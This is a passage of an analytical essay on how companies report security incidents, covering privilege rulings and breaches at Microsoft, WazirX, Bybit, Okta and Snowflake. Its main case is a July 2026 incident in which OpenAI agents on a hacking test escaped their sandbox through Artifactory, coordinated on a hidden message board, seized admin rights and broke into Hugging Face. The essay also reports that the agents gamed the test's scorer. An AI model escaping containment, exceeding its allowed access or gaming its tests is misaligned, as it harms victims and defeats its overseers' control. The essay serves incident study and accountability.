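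In two 2021 rulings, companies lost legal protection from disclosure for their data breach reports, partly because they had put the investigations to practical use. Clark Hill, itself a law firm, had shared its report with IT staff and the FBI. The report also contained security recommendations, and the court concluded that Clark Hill had wanted a security expert's advice. In the case of the retail chain Rutter's, the forensic firm had worked alongside the company's own technicians. After these decisions, a lawyer would sensibly advise the next client to show the report to fewer people and leave out the recommendations.

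*Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) reports a defence lawyer's advice to assume that privilege will not cover communications with a forensic firm. The trend also reached Australia, where a federal court ordered the health insurer Medibank to produce three reports by Deloitte, according to *Cybersecurity Awareness Month 2025* (Baker Donelson, 2025).

Courts have protected some investigations from disclosure. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for the payment card industry and another for its lawyers, and kept the second confidential. The Capital One court likewise protected a separate analysis by the accounting firm PwC because the bank's general counsel had commissioned it to inform legal advice, as Akin Gump noted.

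The most important recent ruling in companies' favour concerned a bribery investigation rather than a data breach. FirstEnergy, an electricity company, hired lawyers to investigate after prosecutors alleged that it had bribed an Ohio politician. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, protected the results from disclosure. It held that the reason for investigating matters more than what the company later does with the advice, according to National Law Review's *Court Decision Provides Guidance on Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026). The ruling may make it safer for companies in those states to write things down, but it gives them no more reason to publish.

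### Showing an analysis to the other side

A developer and the organisation it harmed would each need to see the other's analysis to write a joint report on causes. A 2023 ruling about the American Medical Collection Agency, a debt collector, suggests that sharing those analyses could end their legal protection. Third parties had received a short forensic analysis of the breach, and a federal court in New Jersey held that disclosing it to possible opponents had also ended work-product protection for the full report. The Legal Intelligencer's *How 'FirstEnergy' Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026) quotes the decision as saying that the short version had revealed the "goals, scope, methodology, and findings" of the investigation.

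A developer that shows the victim its analysis risks having to disclose it to everyone else who sues. An exception lets parties with a common legal interest, such as a supplier and a customer defending against the same class action, exchange privileged material under a written agreement. Parties in dispute with each other generally cannot use it. The law therefore makes analysis easier to share when both sides would benefit from telling the same story than when one might correct the other.

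The Legal Intelligencer's article, by lawyers who defend companies after breaches, recommends giving customers a separate summary of what happened, when, and which data the breach affected. Schwarcz and colleagues found that suppliers usually gave business partners even less, in short oral updates. A joint factual record would carry less legal risk than a joint explanation, though a lawyer with a cautious client might resist both.

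### Whether firms would investigate less without privilege

Supporters of privilege argue that a company will look harder for its own mistakes if its opponents cannot read the results. The Sixth Circuit accepted this argument in the FirstEnergy case, warning that the lower court's approach would discourage "full and frank communication" between companies and the lawyers investigating their wrongdoing (Foley & Lardner's *Sixth Circuit Protects Internal Investigation Materials from Disclosure in Civil Suit* (2025)). JD Supra's *Cybersecurity* similarly says that a company can reasonably fear that a claimant will use a weakness documented in a post-breach audit against it.

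The interviews partly support this defence of privilege. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% produced none afterwards. These are one person's estimates, but they fit the claim that companies write less when protection is unreliable. Critics therefore can't assume that companies would write the missing reports if courts abolished privilege.

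Courts rarely shield pre-breach security tests from disclosure, but most of the people interviewed thought companies ran them anyway, because preventing an attack is worth more than avoiding a document that could be used against them. A few lawyers toned down the results. Companies' willingness to run these tests is compatible with the findings on investigations after a breach, because companies can expect a lawsuit by then, whereas before a breach it is only a possibility.

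Few breaches lead to lawsuits, and many of those suits end before the parties exchange documents. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that specialist law firms exaggerate this danger partly to keep leading investigations. The interviews make that plausible but cannot establish the lawyers' motives.

One proposed reform would let companies investigate breaches, write reports and share them with insurers or business partners without losing legal privilege, whether or not a lawyer was involved. In exchange, they would have to disclose standard facts about each breach. A more ambitious version would collect logs and other evidence through a separate process and make them available to claimants. The payment card industry already does something like this by requiring a certified investigator to report on breaches of card data.

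This resembles the rule that lets a jury hear the accident board's facts but not its conclusions. It suits AI incidents better than abolishing privilege, because a developer must be able to discuss why its model misbehaved without producing evidence for a claimant. The public would still need someone other than the developer to decide which facts count as standard, and a form designed for stolen data would not cover a model's training history.

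### The Cyber Safety Review Board

For three years the United States had a public body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, that reviewed major cyber incidents. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it started in February 2022 with 15 members from government agencies and companies such as Google and Verizon, who served alongside their other jobs. CISA, the cybersecurity agency of the Department of Homeland Security, managed and funded the board, according to MeriTalk.

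The US Cyber Safety Review Board could not subpoena anyone. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress for that power in 2023 but did not get it, so the board depended on what companies agreed to provide. Its industry members could also have a stake in the findings. When the board reviewed an intrusion at Microsoft, its deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, recused herself. Her replacement, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft competitor, but had since left. Recusal removes the most obvious conflicts, but it also excludes some of the people who best understand how a large cloud company works.

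The Microsoft review was still the board's most impressive work. In 2023, hackers whom the board linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the Exchange Online email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The State Department, a customer, noticed first because it had paid extra for detailed logs. That September, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. By November it had told the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about a correction.

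No customer could have forced that correction, because the disputed events had happened inside Microsoft's network. In its April 2024 report, the board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, but acknowledged that nobody knew how the hackers had got the key. Two months later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft had cooperated with the review, presumably in part because the federal government is a very large customer, and a developer without such a customer might not cooperate.

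The government also influenced which incidents the board examined. Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds intrusion, which had reached several federal agencies. The board instead studied a flaw in the software library Log4j, and it never examined SolarWinds.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that the memo cited "eliminating the misuse of resources" and also covered the department's other advisory committees. These included an AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The dismissals halted the review board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies (SC Media's *Trump's disbanding of Cyber Safety Review Board draws ire*).

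In May 2025 senators urged the department to re-establish the board (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), but the department does not appear to have appointed new members since. Unlike the accident board, which Congress created by statute, this board was created by a president's order, so a new administration could dismiss all its members within days. An AI board created the same way would be just as easy to close while it was investigating a company with allies in government.

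### When each side's reviewer clears its client

When no board investigates, a supplier and its customer usually investigate separately. In July 2024, thieves took about $230 million from WazirX, an Indian cryptocurrency exchange. They emptied a wallet that ran on a platform belonging to Liminal, a custody firm in Singapore. A transfer needed three signatures from WazirX and then Liminal's approval, so the fault might have been in either company's systems.

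WazirX pointed to a mismatch between what Liminal's interface displayed and the transaction that went through. Fortune India reported that WazirX hired Mandiant, which found no evidence of compromise on three laptops WazirX staff had used to sign transactions. Liminal replied that nobody had breached its infrastructure and that its other wallets, including others belonging to WazirX, were safe. It then cited a Grant Thornton review of its own systems, which also found no evidence of compromise, according to Invezz's *WazirX hack audit clears Liminal Custody of involvement in $230 million breach* (2024).

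Both reviews could be right. Mandiant's finding covered only three of WazirX's laptops, and an intruder may have left no trace where Grant Thornton looked. WazirX and Liminal each held their own logs, and neither disclosed a review of both sets. Readers could not check Grant Thornton's work. According to crypto.news' *Audit finds $230m WazirX hack originated outside Liminal Custody*, Liminal announced the conclusion without publishing the findings and was still waiting for an "end-to-end review".

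The companies agreed that the transaction data did not match but disagreed about whose systems had caused the mismatch. Liminal later complained that WazirX had blamed it within hours without publishing a detailed account. It cited Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lender, as a better example. Radiant had traced a similar theft to malware on its own signers' devices, and the same kind of explanation would clear Liminal. In January 2025 the American, Japanese and South Korean governments blamed North Korea for the WazirX theft, but that did not settle which company's defences had failed. Neither company seems to have withdrawn its version. Other exchanges could learn not to trust a single screen when approving a transfer, but they could not learn which part of such a system to repair.

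### When the customer has a copy of the evidence

Bybit, a larger exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 in a theft that also began with a misleading screen. Its staff had approved a transfer through a website run by Safe, which makes wallet software. At first, Safe said it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised the website.

Bybit hired two forensic firms, Sygnia and Verichains, which found tampered code from Safe's website stored on the signers' computers. A public web archive had also kept a copy. The firms found no sign that Bybit's own infrastructure had been compromised, and Bybit published their preliminary reports five days after the theft. Safe confirmed the same day that intruders had got in through the computer of one of its developers. Mandiant, working for Safe, found that the computer had been compromised more than two weeks before the theft.

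Bybit's reviewers could show that the malicious code had come from Safe but not how it had got there, because Safe held the developer's computer and the cloud records. Safe's admission that it was the source was against its own interest, which makes the shared conclusion far more credible than either review in the WazirX case. The admission also followed evidence that Safe could not explain away. Other wallet makers could learn from the case to watch for changes to the code on their websites, and exchanges could learn to check large transfers on a separate system.

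After an AI incident, the victim might have equally good proof of what an agent did to its servers. But it would not have a copy of the agent's instructions, so the developer would be under less pressure to confirm an embarrassing explanation.

### When customers notice first

Okta manages logins for thousands of companies. In autumn 2023 an intruder got into its customer-support system and used files from it to target several customers. Three of them, 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, detected suspicious activity on their own systems and contacted Okta before it notified them of a breach. BeyondTrust warned Okta on October 2.

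Okta held the support system's logs but for two weeks did not find the relevant downloads, because it was searching the wrong kind of record. On October 13, BeyondTrust gave Okta a network address that the intruder had used, and with it Okta found them. Neither company had enough evidence to find the downloads alone.

Okta announced the breach on October 20. Two of its customers, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, published their own accounts the same day, and a third, 1Password, followed three days later. Okta did not explain the cause until November 3. The customers' own staff had investigated, and their reports gave other Okta customers specific signs to look for. Cloudflare also publicly urged Okta to take reports of compromise more seriously. Okta would probably have removed that advice from a report it had to approve.

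The customers' early reports were valuable, but both they and Okta's own account were incomplete. Okta first counted 134 affected customers, then disclosed in late November that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system. Stroz Friedberg, a forensic firm hired by Okta, later found no further malicious activity. Cloudflare, one of the customers, had written in October that the attack had not affected its systems. In February 2024 it disclosed that it had failed to replace some of the stolen credentials and that an intruder had used them in November.

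### A joint statement without the customers

In 2024 thieves stole data that many companies had stored with Snowflake, a cloud data firm. Snowflake hired CrowdStrike and Mandiant to investigate. In a joint statement at the start of June, the three firms said they had found no evidence that a flaw or breach in Snowflake's platform had caused the thefts, and that the thieves had targeted accounts protected only by a password. They also disclosed that an intruder had used a former employee's credentials to enter demonstration accounts.

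Mandiant had already been investigating for one of the affected customers, so it knew more than what Snowflake gave it. But the customers did not sign the statement. Snowflake held the platform's access records, while customers and their contractors owned many of the computers from which thieves had earlier stolen the passwords. The three signatories could agree easily because Snowflake was paying the other two. A reader would learn much less from their statement than from one that Snowflake and an angry customer had both approved.

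Mandiant's fuller report a week later was useful because it explained that some of the stolen passwords were years old and still worked, and it gave companies signs of intrusion to search for. Mandiant attributed every case it had handled to stolen customer credentials. That may be accurate, but it doesn't settle whether Snowflake should have allowed accounts without a second login check. In July, Snowflake let customers' administrators require this check for all their users, which suggests that Snowflake also had something to fix.

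No one publicly corrected the joint statement's main finding. Hudson Rock, a security firm, had published a different explanation that blamed a Snowflake employee's stolen login, but removed it after receiving a letter from Snowflake's lawyers. That explanation may have been wrong, but removing it under legal pressure did not help outsiders find out whether it was.

People whose data was stolen have since sued Snowflake and several of its customers. More than 500 million people were allegedly affected, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*. In October 2025 a judge allowed negligence claims by Los Angeles parents and students to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025). The dispute over who should have required better logins is now in court, where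 documents that neither side chose to publish may emerge.

### The breaches that left no report

These four cases became public for reasons that most breaches lack. Anyone can watch a huge transfer on a public blockchain. The Snowflake thieves advertised the stolen data for sale. The three companies that detected the Okta intrusion sell security products, so publicity about the detection was good for their business. A supplier and customer who settle quietly need not publish anything, and their agreement may forbid it, so nobody can count these settlements.

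Selective publication could mislead the public even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose 100 companies commission reviews and half of the reviews clear the company that paid. If companies publicise 80% of the favourable reviews and 10% of the unfavourable ones, outsiders see 45 reviews, of which 40 clear the client. These percentages are invented, but lawyers described this kind of selection to Schwarcz and colleagues, saying they avoided reports when the findings were bad. A published review that clears its client is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and any bias towards the client weakens it further.

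It is also risky to conclude from Bybit and Safe that separate investigations tend to converge, because two companies whose findings are likely to conflict have an extra reason to settle before either publishes. Hugging Face announced its break-in before it knew that the agents belonged to one of its own customers. If OpenAI had called first, and no law had required a public report, the two companies could have dealt with the matter privately.

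## How OpenAI and Hugging Face reported the same intrusion

Over six weeks, OpenAI and Hugging Face published separate accounts of the July 2026 intrusion. They shared some of their evidence but never wrote a joint report.

### The intrusion in outline

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, the JFrog program that OpenAI ran as a go-between. According to OpenAI's August report, agents in training discovered in May that they could also use Artifactory to leave notes for one another. By late May some had reached the internet through it, and a month later others gave themselves administrator rights. Their activity overloaded the program on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter settings, but agents were back on the internet within two days.

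On July 9 they took over an application that one of Modal's customers had left open to the public. They also collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. From July 11 they used these credentials and weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes datasets to get into its production servers. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. Agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

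### A notice about an unknown attacker

Hugging Face published its first notice on July 16, when it was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data. It had informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

The notice correctly described the attacker as an autonomous AI system, apparently built on tools for security research. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it and suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download. Both suggestions were wrong, because a leading lab was testing its own models with reduced safeguards.

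Hugging Face was less frank about how its alarms had performed than about the attacker. In the notice, it credited the discovery to an AI system that had correlated signals from its security tools. Eleven days later it admitted that nobody had connected those signals during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Several tools had raised alerts, but these did not get the priority they deserved. The two statements are compatible if the system made the connection late, but someone who read only the first would think the defences had worked rather well.

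### How the two inquiries met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems.

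While tracing this activity, the responders found the outside storage account the agents had been using. It contained Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced when OpenAI asked it on July 20 to revoke them. Hugging Face had also found the account, along with the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

The credentials alone only suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident, since several thieves can hold the same stolen password. OpenAI wrote that the credentials made this "possible". The storage account and the server name made a coincidence very unlikely.

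Before that call, Hugging Face had a server name but had not identified the culprit. OpenAI had the culprit's transcripts but had apparently not searched them for Hugging Face. OpenAI's request was a routine security measure that owners of stolen credentials depend on. Without it, the two companies might have taken much longer to find the connection.

They might also have found it sooner. When OpenAI asked on July 17 whether its data was safe, Hugging Face could have sent the storage account's name and the suspicious server name, if it had found them by then. BeyondTrust similarly helped Okta by passing on a single network address. A victim that does not know its attacker could reasonably send such identifiers to any customer who asks, because the customer may recognise one as its own.

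This history of the match comes from OpenAI, whose two accounts differ on the date of first contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology compiled from OpenAI's conference talk in August, gives July 16. OpenAI's written report gives July 17.

### What "partner" suggested

OpenAI announced its responsibility on July 21, a day after the match, in a post titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title leaves out whose model was being evaluated and who attacked whom. Axios included both in its headline that day, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

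OpenAI's choice can be read generously. The companies were working together, and OpenAI stated in the body of the post that its models had driven the incident. It credited Hugging Face's team with detecting and stopping the activity on its own servers. According to Agentpedia (2026), OpenAI also wrote on social media that its models had "compromised Hugging Face production", directly after a sentence about partnering. A company trying to hide its role would not have written that or published so quickly.

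OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. This was useful because Hugging Face had complained on July 16 that commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack. In a statement published on OpenAI's website, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked the company but also said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret", which reads as a criticism of OpenAI's own secrecy.

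A sceptic would notice that Hugging Face accepted a benefit from OpenAI, which had harmed it, six days before publishing its own technical account. OpenAI's post also reads in places like an advertisement. It describes the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encourages other defenders to apply for the same programme. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek thought the capabilities were unremarkable. He wrote that an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable tools could have escaped in this way, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes (isolated test environments). His comment appears in *8 posts tagged “openai-hugging-face-incident”* (Willison, 2026).

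The framing misled people. A notice on Bournemouth University's computer security site introduced OpenAI's post as the result of "a joint investigation". JFrog, which was working with OpenAI at the time, wrote that OpenAI and Hugging Face had "jointly disclosed" the incident. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI and Hugging Face reveal security incident during model evaluation* went further and reported that the companies had been evaluating models together and had contained the breach before it did significant damage. The title of OpenAI's post made it easy to think the evaluation was shared, but the claim about containment was partly NeuronFeed's own mistake.

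OpenAI's text was therefore more honest than its title. It is harder to judge whether the access and the friendly tone influenced what Hugging Face published. In its next report, Hugging Face harshly criticised its own security but largely left OpenAI to explain the escape from OpenAI's test environment.

### Twenty-three pages and seven bullet points

Hugging Face's technical timeline of July 27 had four authors and more than 130 other signatories. It gave times to the minute and included commands the agents had used. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face said it was releasing the details "because the technique matters more than the incident", according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. That is a good reason for a defender to publish, though it also turns attention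 away from who was to blame.

Hugging Face was candid about its mistakes in the timeline. A shared internal account had far too many rights, and the agents stole its credential and gained administrator access to several groups of servers at once. noze considered this one bad setting more consequential than any of the previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face also warned that the agents had disguised their traffic so well that a simple search of its logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Another victim could use that warning when deciding which passwords to replace.

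The figure of five customer datasets, by contrast, made the intrusion sound smaller than it was because, as Dubach points out, it covers only customer content. The agents had also read an internal database, reached production systems and obtained permission to change source code. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to read stores of credentials and keys, but the agents opened one object that held 136 keys. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any software it distributes.

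OpenAI replied the next day with seven bullet points. Forlini, who had printed out Hugging Face's 23-page timeline, found them slight by comparison. But some of the bullets contained facts that Hugging Face could not have supplied. OpenAI named Artifactory and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It added that agents in other evaluations had accessed "a few" more accounts, which Hugging Face's investigation could not have found because they had nothing to do with its servers.

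OpenAI also revised its description of the models. On July 21 it had mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model", which most people would take to mean a coming product. It now said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that it had encrypted the model and withdrawn it from researchers. It was still unclear how many models had taken part. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told Forlini that the company had named two but had described "a combination", and in August OpenAI settled on two.

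On July 29 OpenAI added that CrowdStrike was helping to check its findings and that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, were assessing the models' behaviour. OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, but the corrections to the timeline came from sources other than OpenAI.

### Corrections from the firms in between

In the first version of its account, Hugging Face wrote that the agents had abused "a public code-evaluation external sandbox hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure". The provider was Modal, and a reader might conclude that its defences had failed. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, corrected this impression through Reuters on July 28, and Modal added in a note that it never makes applications public by default.

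Hugging Face changed its text within about a day. The version that Schneier reprinted describes the application as "hosted by a user of a third-party infrastructure provider", which places the fault with a customer of the cloud company instead of the company itself.

The researchers who maintain the test had a similar problem. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from an unnamed source, that the open application had links to CyberGym, an older benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley group that built ExploitGym. Readers could easily infer that the researchers had left their own system exposed. According to The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm* (2026), Jingxuan He, one of the researchers, said that many copies of CyberGym exist, that he did not know who had set up this one, and that whoever did had failed to secure it.

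On July 30 Hugging Face clarified that the ExploitGym maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the open application and labelled it CyberGym. According to Dubach, the application had an opening to the internet that the original CyberGym lacks. Hugging Face also softened its claim about the five stolen datasets. It had called them "challenge solutions", but now wrote only that their names and files suggested a connection with the two benchmarks.

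OpenAI left some of this out of its August report. It repeated Modal's assurance but referred to "a publicly accessible CyberGym application hosted on Modal" without explaining that someone outside the project had set up the application. A person who read only OpenAI's report could blame the Berkeley researchers, whom Hugging Face had cleared a month earlier.

OpenAI's accounts also differ on how exposed the application was. OpenAI wrote in its August report that the application required no authentication, while Willison understood from the talk that it had a weak access key. The difference matters to the customer that owned the application. The agents took over its application too, but the other parties' accounts present it mainly as the one that left its application exposed. None of the accounts names the customer, whereas Modal and the Berkeley group had spokespeople whom reporters could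 call.

JFrog gave its own account in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), announcing that it had fixed the Artifactory flaws for all customers. It stressed that OpenAI ran the software itself, and that customers of JFrog's cloud service get such fixes immediately. Willison counted eight flaws in the release notes that JFrog credited to OpenAI's staff.

Two of JFrog's claims look weaker beside OpenAI's report. JFrog wrote that OpenAI had disclosed the flaws "immediately". OpenAI reported a first flaw on July 6, the day after responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory. But one of its internal teams had seen agents getting forbidden internet access around May 26, almost six weeks earlier. (That team may not have known that a flaw in JFrog's product was the cause.)

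JFrog also said in August that OpenAI had been running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. This is wrong if the first event was the takeover that began on June 26. It may be right if JFrog was counting from July 5, when responders discovered the takeover, but by July 8 agents had escaped again through another flaw. Both firms had reasons to favour an account of a fast repair, and only OpenAI's detailed chronology showed how much the claim depends on the starting date.

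### From the conference talk to the August report

OpenAI gave its first full chronology on August 5, in a talk added late to the programme of the Black Hat security conference. It revealed that agents had begun leaving one another notes in May and had built an improvised message board, and it showed the audience some of the messages. But the talk was less clear than a document would have been. Willison, who watched the video closely, could not tell whether the agents had been in training or taking a test, and suspected that training was the key to the whole affair. According to the August report, agents learned the habits in training and broke into Hugging Face during tests.

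Willison's chronology of the talk includes no warning before the July 4 outage. In the report, OpenAI disclosed two: the internal team's observation in May and the June 27 alert, after which staff let the run continue. The responders who handled that alert already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. Yet OpenAI wrote that in early July the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. It did not explain why the information had not reached them.

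The report includes other admissions that an outsider could hardly have obtained. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that OpenAI had never seen any model solve, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI concluded that giving persistent models tasks that may be impossible had encouraged them to look for ways round the rules. It also calculated that the monitoring it has now installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

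OpenAI mixed these admissions with reassurance. In one heading, it states that tests like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment", although agents had been escaping from its research environment since May. In a separate subsection, it argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have caught the behaviour. That may be true and is useful to its customers, but it does not explain why the research models lacked comparable monitoring.

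### The two main reports side by side

The table compares Hugging Face's timeline, as noze, Dubach and Schneier present it, with OpenAI's final report.

| | Hugging Face, July 27 | OpenAI, August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | July 9 to 13 | April 20 to July 20 |
| Agents first have full control inside the open application | July 9, 04:01 UTC | July 9, 11:34 UTC |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | July 11 | July 11 |
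| Main measure of scale | About 17,600 recovered actions | Agents ran code on 41 production servers |
| Technical detail | Commands, code and minute-by-minute times | Prose and a timed list of events, with no code |
| Outside firms named | Modal, and Anthropic as maker of the models that refused to help | JFrog and Modal, but not "Organization 1" |
| Own faults admitted | An internal account with excessive rights; warning signals that nobody combined | Early alerts that led to no shutdown; rewards for rule-breaking in training; weak monitoring |

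The reports agree on when the agents entered Hugging Face and when the intrusion ended. This is reassuring, but the reports aren't fully independent. OpenAI contributed to the first and had a month to read it before publishing the second.

OpenAI and Hugging Face disagree by seven and a half hours about when the agents gained full control inside the Modal customer's application. Hugging Face probably has the better evidence, because it recovered logs from the application and OpenAI described its own time only as the first "confirmed" one. The two companies may have been dating different events. Neither has publicly explained the gap, which would matter to someone checking logs from the morning of July 9.

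The companies' measures of scale can't be converted into each other, because one server may account for thousands of actions, and most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Forlini. They also described the attacker differently. Hugging Face wrote of "an autonomous AI agent" in the summary quoted by skybrian (2026) in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI, which could see the message board, described many agents in separate test runs passing tools and stolen credentials to one another. This difference matters to defenders because shutting out a single persistent intruder may end an attack, but a member of a group can pass on what it has learned before it loses access.

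OpenAI, the developer, was sometimes blunter about the severity of the intrusion than Hugging Face, the victim. Hugging Face reported finding no bulk extraction from its internal database. OpenAI described a "large-scale exfiltration" of other material from Hugging Face's cloud systems, including the full history of one private code repository. Both statements can be true because they concern different data. However, OpenAI wrote in its main summary that the agents had gained administrator-level access to only one group of servers, while Hugging Face reported several. OpenAI also mentioned several later in the same report.

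Only OpenAI could disclose that its agents had used Hugging Face users' leaked credentials as early as May. On May 26, about six weeks before the period the timeline covers, the agents created a repository and set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI found no evidence that this misuse was connected with the July intrusion.

Neither company published the exact prompt. ExploitGym comes with standard instructions that a lab can use unchanged or rewrite, and OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about the omission. OpenAI's own follow-up experiments suggest that the wording matters, even for models that persist in getting round obstacles. The tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. Without the prompt, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers had told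 the agents to stay inside the test environment.

### How the accounts fare on the four tests

The two companies' accounts are much more complete together than either could have been alone. Hugging Face did not know about the alerts or the training history, and OpenAI could not have explained why several security tools at Hugging Face reacted without anyone recognising the intrusion as a whole. The largest gaps are in OpenAI's half and include the prompt and the reasoning behind the June 27 decision. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to misbehaving models, but did not promise to publish the result.

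The accounts became more accurate over time, mostly because someone outside objected or a company looked again. Hugging Face could easily correct its web page, but people who had read or printed the first version would not necessarily see the corrections, and Forlini described the change about Modal as one made "quietly". Dubach thinks changing a claim is no failure as long as the correction is dated. The companies shared evidence but still made the same mistake. Both explained the attack as an attempt to steal answers, whereas METR (2026) concluded from the transcripts that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

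Other organisations learned more, and sooner, than they would have from a joint report. Hugging Face could warn defenders on July 16 because it did not need the agreement of a company it had not yet identified. Its technical timeline came out 30 days before OpenAI's report. If the two companies had been required to sign one text, the timeline would probably have had to wait for OpenAI's lawyers and outside experts. The drawback of publishing separately was that nobody had to reconcile the details. The companies could have fixed much of that by writing a short shared chronology, because they would have had to agree on the times on July 9 and on whether the agents had controlled one group of servers or several.

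Some claims in the accounts are more credible than others. OpenAI's figures for the damage at Hugging Face are fairly credible, because Hugging Face has its own logs and could object. OpenAI's admissions about ignored warnings are credible because they hurt OpenAI. Its reassurances about what its leaders did not know in early July, and about how well its new monitoring would have worked, are less credible, because Hugging Face could not check them and OpenAI benefits if people accept them.

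## The outside review that OpenAI invited

On August 26, the day OpenAI published its technical report, three outsiders who had read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents published their own account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was on contract to METR. They could check claims that Hugging Face could not, including claims about the reasons the agents had written down for attacking it.

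### The terms

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on July 29 to a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the reviewers free use of its models, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. METR is funded by donations, while AI companies give it access and free model use. This free use doesn't enrich anyone at METR, but three people could not have reviewed the evidence without it, so OpenAI controlled the pace of the work as well as the documents. OpenAI first capped the text they could process at 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute, and had raised the cap tenfold by the third visit.

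The reviewers were to establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked them to add a seventh question, whether ExploitGym, the hacking test, had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI had handled its own investigation.

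So the reviewers could find fault with the test, which a university group had built, but not with OpenAI's training. They answered that the test probably had contributed. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat. This answer is convincing, and OpenAI admitted in its report that training had sometimes rewarded rule-breaking. But someone who read only the review would learn far more about the test's faults than about OpenAI's.

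OpenAI also set the dates for the review to cover, June 26 to July 13. By its account, agents first gained administrator control of its Artifactory software on June 26 and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on July 13. Those dates are sensible for a history of the break-in, but they exclude the habits that agents had picked up in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own network that continued until July 19. The review's questions also didn't cover the June 27 alert, after which staff let the test continue, even though it fell within the dates.

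OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the review's scope and terms. Hardly anything in the transcripts was public, so this right covered almost all the evidence. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. The published report quotes thirty and paraphrases others, marking the paraphrases with brackets. The reviewers state at the top that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This helps readers judge how much to worry about the gaps, though they have to take the reviewers' word for it.

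METR had accepted stricter terms before. When it reviewed safety tests on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss (METR, 2025), a nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. At least formally, the power to refuse approval gives a company more control than the power only to redact.

OpenAI received six versions of the 2026 review and commented on more than secrets, and the reviewers changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not have noticed where the two differed. For example, both describe an agent finding Hugging Face users' login credentials on the internet on July 10, and both quote the same line from its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the agent found two working credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of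 its technical report, gives the number as 14. They may have counted different things, but neither account explains the difference.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

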